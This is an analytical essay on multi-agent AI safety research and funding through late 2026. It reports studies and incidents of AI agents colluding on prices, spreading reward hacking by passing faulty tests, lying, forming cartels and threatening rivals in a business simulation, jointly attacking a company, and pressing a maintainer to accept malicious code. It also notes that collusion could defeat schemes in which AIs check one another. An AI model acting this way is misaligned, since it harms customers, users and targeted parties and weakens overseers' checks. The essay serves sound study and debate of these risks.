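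Language models can collude as well. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods with identical wholesale prices, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without private communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny using a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but sellers with the same costs also end up charging the same price when they compete hard. Anthropic doesn't report the price levels, which would show whether the agents were colluding or competing.

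Collusion can be hard to tell from teamwork, as *COLOSSEUM*, a benchmark by Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), shows. The researchers gave teams of agents a shared task and let some members talk privately. They then measured how far the team's result fell short of what it should have achieved, and had another language model judge the messages. Most of the 19 models showed some tendency to collude without being told to. But agents that planned to collude often failed to act on the plan, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Their example of a private message sent without instructions to collude is fairly innocent, with one agent telling another which task it is taking and suggesting that they avoid duplicating work.

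Collusion could also weaken safety schemes in which AI systems check one another, because these schemes depend on the systems not siding together.

### Cheating that spreads

Bad behaviour can also spread between agents that have no conflict and no secret agreement. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Each agent had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Agents were instructed not to use tricks to get past a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

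When agents using the model GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and let them read a record of their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In a more controlled experiment, he varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. The first accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9 to 86 per cent with GPT-4.1.

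These results show that what an agent sees can drastically change its behaviour, even when no other agent is involved. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after Vaid told them the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 84 of 84 when the cheat came from a teammate. Much of the problem therefore lies in the single agent, which seems to treat the system's acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat. A developer could test for this weakness by showing a lone agent an invented record of an accepted cheat. The weakness varies by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

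Other agents matter because they can introduce a cheat and spread it. Vaid planted one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but only to 12 per cent if honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating did not always spread. Catching a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats, 59 still cheated.

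Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Still, the results support the weaker version of Hammond's premise. Reward hacking is a familiar problem in single agents, and contact with other agents can make it much worse.

### Do recent incidents confirm the warning?

The Cooperative AI Foundation believes that recent events have borne out the 2025 report. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), its research strategist, William Anderson, describes three incidents. In the first, OpenAI agents worked together to attack the AI company Hugging Face while trying to get the answers to a test of their hacking skills. In the second, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and some copies of it coordinated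 with agents in other test runs. In the third, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used a team of Claude agents for espionage.

Anderson argues that being in a group made the OpenAI agents behave worse. One agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing so, much like the agents in Vaid's experiments. But he also gives reasons to blame the individual agents, which would probably not have found one another's messages unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Anderson calls his claims about the incident somewhat speculative, and outside investigations were still under way when he wrote.

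He also thinks the agents may have succeeded only because they shared techniques. Anthropic's evidence on this is mixed. Its 45 agents working together found 266 software flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately. But the group processed about four times as much text and searched more of the code. Within the same parts of the code, the two methods were about equally efficient. Anderson replies that coordination probably helps more in a real attack, where a group can do more before the defenders respond.

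In the espionage case, people chose the goal and divided up the work, so it was misuse of a group of agents rather than a failure between the agents themselves. Anderson reasonably takes it as a sign that safeguards designed for one agent may not protect against a group.

The 2025 report did warn that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals, but it covers so many risks that almost any incident involving several agents would match one. None of the three incidents illustrates Hammond's central worry, in which agents faithfully serve different principals and leave them all worse off. The OpenAI agents belonged to one company and did something it had not authorised, the copies of Mythos 5 were misbehaving in a test, and the espionage agents all worked for the same hackers. The incidents are a good reason to test agents in groups, but they provide little evidence about how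 often loyal agents will fail their users.

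## Is this work neglected, and should it be a priority now?

Hammond's first premise is that agents working for different people will interact, which is necessary for loyal agents to fail their users in the way he fears. When he spoke in December 2023, this was mostly a forecast, because few such systems existed. There are now three more years of evidence about it. That evidence is also relevant to his third premise, that too few people work on the risks, because he and his co-authors attributed the neglect partly to the rarity of such systems.

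### How far the multi-agent world has arrived

In the 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues expected the competitive edge of autonomous agents, along with publicity and technical progress, to drive further adoption. They added that a developer can spread the high cost of training a model over millions of copies. Groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare at the time, although some already traded million-dollar assets or recommended actions to commanders in battle.

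By late 2026 some groups of AI agents were very large. On 1 September OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on the open Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the effort involved roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. The agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity (a point where the solution breaks down) in finite time. According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, they took about 88 hours and sent one another 2.7 million messages.

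All of those agents worked for OpenAI, however. Hammond worries mainly about outcomes that leave several principals worse off than they needed to be. A group of agents with a single principal can't cause that, though it can miscoordinate or spread errors. In June 2026, Hammond's foundation helped launch a funding call whose research agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, describes most current cases as teams of agents run by one actor. Groups of agents from different actors are only beginning to appear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), which Hammond signed, makes the same assessment.

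Businesses are preparing for agents that deal with other companies' agents. Salivio (2026) reported in *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair* that the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group that promotes common approaches to AI agents, added 97 organisations in February 2026 and reached 146 members. They include payment and telecoms companies. But a membership count doesn't measure how many agents already trade or negotiate with one another. Hammond's forecast has come true for large groups of agents that one organisation runs, but mostly not yet for agents with different principals.

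### How much work there is

Hammond and colleagues gave other reasons for neglect besides rarity in 2025. Researchers had not yet made even one advanced system safe, and several systems are harder to deal with than one. Many of the risks involve people and institutions as much as software, so studying them requires several disciplines. Developers also built and tested each model on its own.

Testing has changed less than deployment. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) acknowledges that most safety evaluations still analyse models in isolation. In August 2026 Anderson looked for multi-agent tests in system cards, which are developers' reports on a new model's abilities and risks. He found some basic tests of ability in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5. The only other example was Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Developers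 do some testing outside system cards, such as Anthropic's 2026 experiments, but the cards contain little about how a model behaves in a group.

The number of specialists is also small. *Theory for aligning multiple AIs*, an undated entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that there are ten full-time researchers. The entry lists work from 2025 and was online by April 2026. It covers only people who use or develop game theory to predict how AI agents will behave together, and it names eight of them, starting with Hammond, along with three organisations. The 2025 report alone had 44 authors, so many people evidently contribute part-time. The list also omits Anthropic's researchers. Ten may be a fair guess for the theory, but it is too low for the whole field.

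The funding call of June 2026 offered up to $10 million from Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Researchers could ask for up to $300,000 for an exploratory project or up to $1 million for a more ambitious one, over one or two years. At those limits, the fund could pay for 33 exploratory projects or 10 ambitious ones. The funders planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's home page still listed no winners on 16 November.

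The multi-agent fund offers at most $10 million for up to two years of safety research worldwide, which is a lot for a field with perhaps ten full-time theorists but not compared with what funders spend on alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded £27 million (about $36 million) to 60 alignment projects in one round, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026). That is more than three times the multi-agent fund's maximum, and the institute expected to open a second round within months. The comparison is rough, because some of the 60 projects may study groups of agents. Spending on the agents themselves is also much higher. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on one mathematical problem in four days.

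Students who want to enter the field still need to find most of their funding elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers $7,000 a year for computing and conferences, but nothing for tuition or living costs.

As of late 2026, a leading AI company and a government agency are paying for research on the subject. The research organisation Apart Research also scheduled a weekend event in November, the *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026), with tracks that match the topics of the funding call. The work is still neglected relative to the alignment of single systems and to the speed at which companies are building large groups of agents. But neglect alone doesn't make it a priority, because a field can also be small when there is little to gain from it.

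### What Hammond wants done

Hammond and colleagues first recommend that developers test agents together. These tests would measure how well each model cooperates, how easily other agents can exploit it, and whether a group has dangerous abilities that its members lack. They also want studies of how well such tests predict behavior in real use. The 2026 funders made realistic test environments their first research area, because without them researchers can't easily tell whether any other method works. Most existing studies use simple games or simulated societies. The funders instead want leading models to interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memories and budgets.

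Agents that meet also need to know whom they are dealing with. If every assistant carried an identifier, a restaurant could see that thirty bookings came from the same one and cancel all but one of them. Agents are harder to identify than cars because they can be copied. If a copy doesn't inherit the original's reputation, a user can escape a bad reputation by starting a new copy, and one user can pose as many. The funders therefore want identifiers that still work when someone copies, modifies or merges agents.

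Being software may also let agents make promises that people can't. Schmidt Sciences invites research on handing decisions to smaller programs whose code others can check, and credits the idea to a 2004 paper by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. The two self-driving cars from the delegation model can show how this works. Each car gets 3 when both take the motorway, and they average 4 when they take turns. Suppose each car hands its choice of route to a short program that the other car can read, and both programs contain the same rule:

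- If the other car's program is identical to this one, take turns on the motorway, starting with the car that has the lower number plate.
- Otherwise, always take the motorway.

Two cars with this program average 4. If one switches to a program that does anything else, the other will take the motorway every morning. The car that switched then gets 3 by joining it there or 2 on the seafront, both worse than 4, so taking turns is now a Nash equilibrium without a court or app to enforce it. The scheme works only if each car can verify that the other will run the program it shows, and even a trivial difference between the two programs would break it.

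The best argument for starting now is that insecure protocols (the shared rules by which agents exchange messages) may be everywhere in ten years. According to the funders' agenda, existing protocols such as A2A tend to be designed more for usefulness than for security, and they become harder to replace as more companies adopt them. The funders therefore want researchers to test and strengthen these protocols instead of designing rivals.

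Hammond and colleagues also want help from outside computer science. They ask who should be liable when no single AI system caused a harm, and what regulators can learn from financial markets, where trading programs have interacted for years. The foundation took this further at a workshop in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The resulting memo recommends five kinds of action, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) lists:

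- Identify: standard identifiers for agents and registries of models, so that people can trace a harmful act to whoever is responsible.
- Evaluate: tests of how agents behave with other systems, including tests for conflict and collusion.
- Monitor: continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that can react as fast as the agents do.
- Report: ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
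- Incentivise: liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards that reward responsible behaviour.

On 10 September 2026 Hammond took part in a seminar on these proposals with specialists in standards, security and evaluation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) says the organisers wanted to discuss which governments, companies and other bodies should carry out each action. Settling this may be harder than agreeing on the list of actions. Identifiers, for example, are of little use unless most developers adopt them, but a developer may save money and trouble by refusing, so getting companies to adopt them is itself a cooperation problem.

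### Would aligned AI solve cooperation for us?

Someone who accepts all this might still want researchers to finish the work on alignment first. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, made a similar argument in a 2021 written exchange with Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley. Critch had described futures in which companies adopt ever more capable AI until people lose control of the economy. In one, shareholders can no longer collect profits from the firms they own on paper.

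Christiano replied that these stories would basically end well if each AI system were well aligned with its user. The people in them accept badly aligned systems because those systems are more capable, and progress on alignment would make that trade-off less severe. He also expected reasonably aligned AI systems to face much the same coordination problems as humans, so he thought research on how existing people and institutions coordinate was generally more valuable than technical work on, say, how several AI systems learn together.

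The argument also applies to AI advisers. If Ann's assistant is loyal and much better than she is at negotiating, it could offer Ben's assistant a deal, or help the restaurants in town write a booking rule. Aligned AI might then soon do the work that human cooperation researchers are doing now, and do it faster.

Critch denied that he saw cooperation as the whole problem. He said people were failing to cooperate on alignment and needed to be good at both. He also disagreed with Christiano about when companies would deploy AI. He expected them to release a system once it was reliable enough to give its owner a competitive advantage, which is a lower standard than being safe in a world full of such systems. Competition could then gradually weaken human control, even if each owner was satisfied at first. They did not resolve this disagreement. Critch also thought Christiano might be undervaluing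 technical work. He gave the example of smart contracts, blockchain programs that carry out agreements automatically, which he saw as a technical insight already changing how people cooperate.

Hammond and colleagues reply more generally in their report that alignment is not enough when people's interests diverge, citing the delegation paper and earlier work by Critch and David Krueger. The delegation proofs don't refute Christiano, though, because he was talking about Critch's stories, not every possible game. Anthropic's experiments partly support Christiano, since its most capable model was better than older ones at sharing information and reaching a truce.

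Timing matters more than either side's general principle. Advisers that don't exist yet can't test the agents companies are deploying today, and companies may have settled on insecure protocols by the time those advisers arrive. The objection is stronger against theoretical work whose results nobody will need for years.

### Will companies fix it for profit?

Companies have good reasons to prevent some of these failures, because a delivery robot that keeps blocking junctions won't sell. Hammond grants this, and in an announcement he signed in June 2026, he expected market forces to deal with some of the problems and others to "fall through the gaps". The funders assess each proposal partly on whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes a commercial solution unlikely, which is one of the criteria in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*.

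Companies have different incentives to fix Hammond's three kinds of failure, which suggests where work might be neglected. Miscoordination mostly hurts the customers of the companies whose agents fail, so those companies will want to fix it. Collusion can benefit companies, and the German petrol stations whose margins rose had no reason to ask for different software. The incentive to prevent conflict falls between these two. Ann faces the same dilemma as the passengers choosing a car, and has no reason to pay for an assistant that holds back while other people's do not. An industry body might help companies agree on a common rule for their assistants, but each would still be tempted to break it. The objection therefore gives charities and governments a good reason to leave most miscoordination to industry, but not conflict or collusion.

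### Could research on cooperation make things worse?

The program that lets two cars take turns would also let two petrol stations fix their prices. Each station's program could charge a high price if the other station's program is identical, and undercut it otherwise. As long as the high price is worth more to each station than a price war, neither gains by switching programs. Unlike the cars' deal, which benefits both passengers, this one costs the stations' customers money.

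Anderson shows that training can be dangerous whether it makes agents defer to other agents or resist their influence. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent played an important part in making them defer to others, which may help explain why they joined in the attack on Hugging Face. In Vending Bench Arena, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and training to withstand hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out of Opus 4.8's training. Anderson concludes that developers are far from knowing how to make agents that cooperate, don't collude and can't be exploited.

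Hammond and colleagues don't treat every cooperative ability as good in itself. Their proposals include limiting agents' power to make commitments, keeping humans involved, and finding ways to detect collusion. The foundation also says it prefers skills that help cooperation more than coercion, but this preference is hard to apply to something like the readable programs, which serve both equally well. Christiano and Critch agreed that better cooperation has another drawback, which is that it brings on future problems sooner, since most of them come from human activity. They still thought it worth having. The danger of misuse is a reason to choose projects carefully, and it is a stronger objection to research that makes agents better at striking deals than to research that detects collusion.

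### Can anyone rank these risks?

Hammond and colleagues describe many risks but do not estimate how likely or severe they are. Without such estimates, nobody can say whether the risks are greater or smaller than the risk of a single misaligned system. Knowing that few people work on the risks doesn't show how large they are. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that each doubling of a field's researchers solves the same further share of its problem. If two problems are equally important, one more researcher is then worth about a hundred times as much in a field of 10 as in a field of 1,000. But if the smaller field's problem is only a hundredth as important, the advantage disappears. So a young researcher can't decide where to work from the number of people in each field alone.

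Christiano preferred to compare general improvements in things like coordination directly with alignment research. When he tried, the general improvements usually looked less cost-effective for solving alignment, though helping with many other problems added a lot to their value. This was one researcher's rough judgement in 2021, before companies had deployed agents in large numbers.

Hammond and colleagues reply, in effect, that the missing estimates are part of the problem. They write that researchers need new methods to find out how likely and severe the risks are, since developers have tested each system in isolation. That is a good reason to fund tests. Even if the risks turned out to be small, the tests would be useful because researchers could return to alignment with more confidence. It is a much weaker reason to fund expensive remedies for unmeasured risks, or to move many people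 out of alignment research before the results are in.
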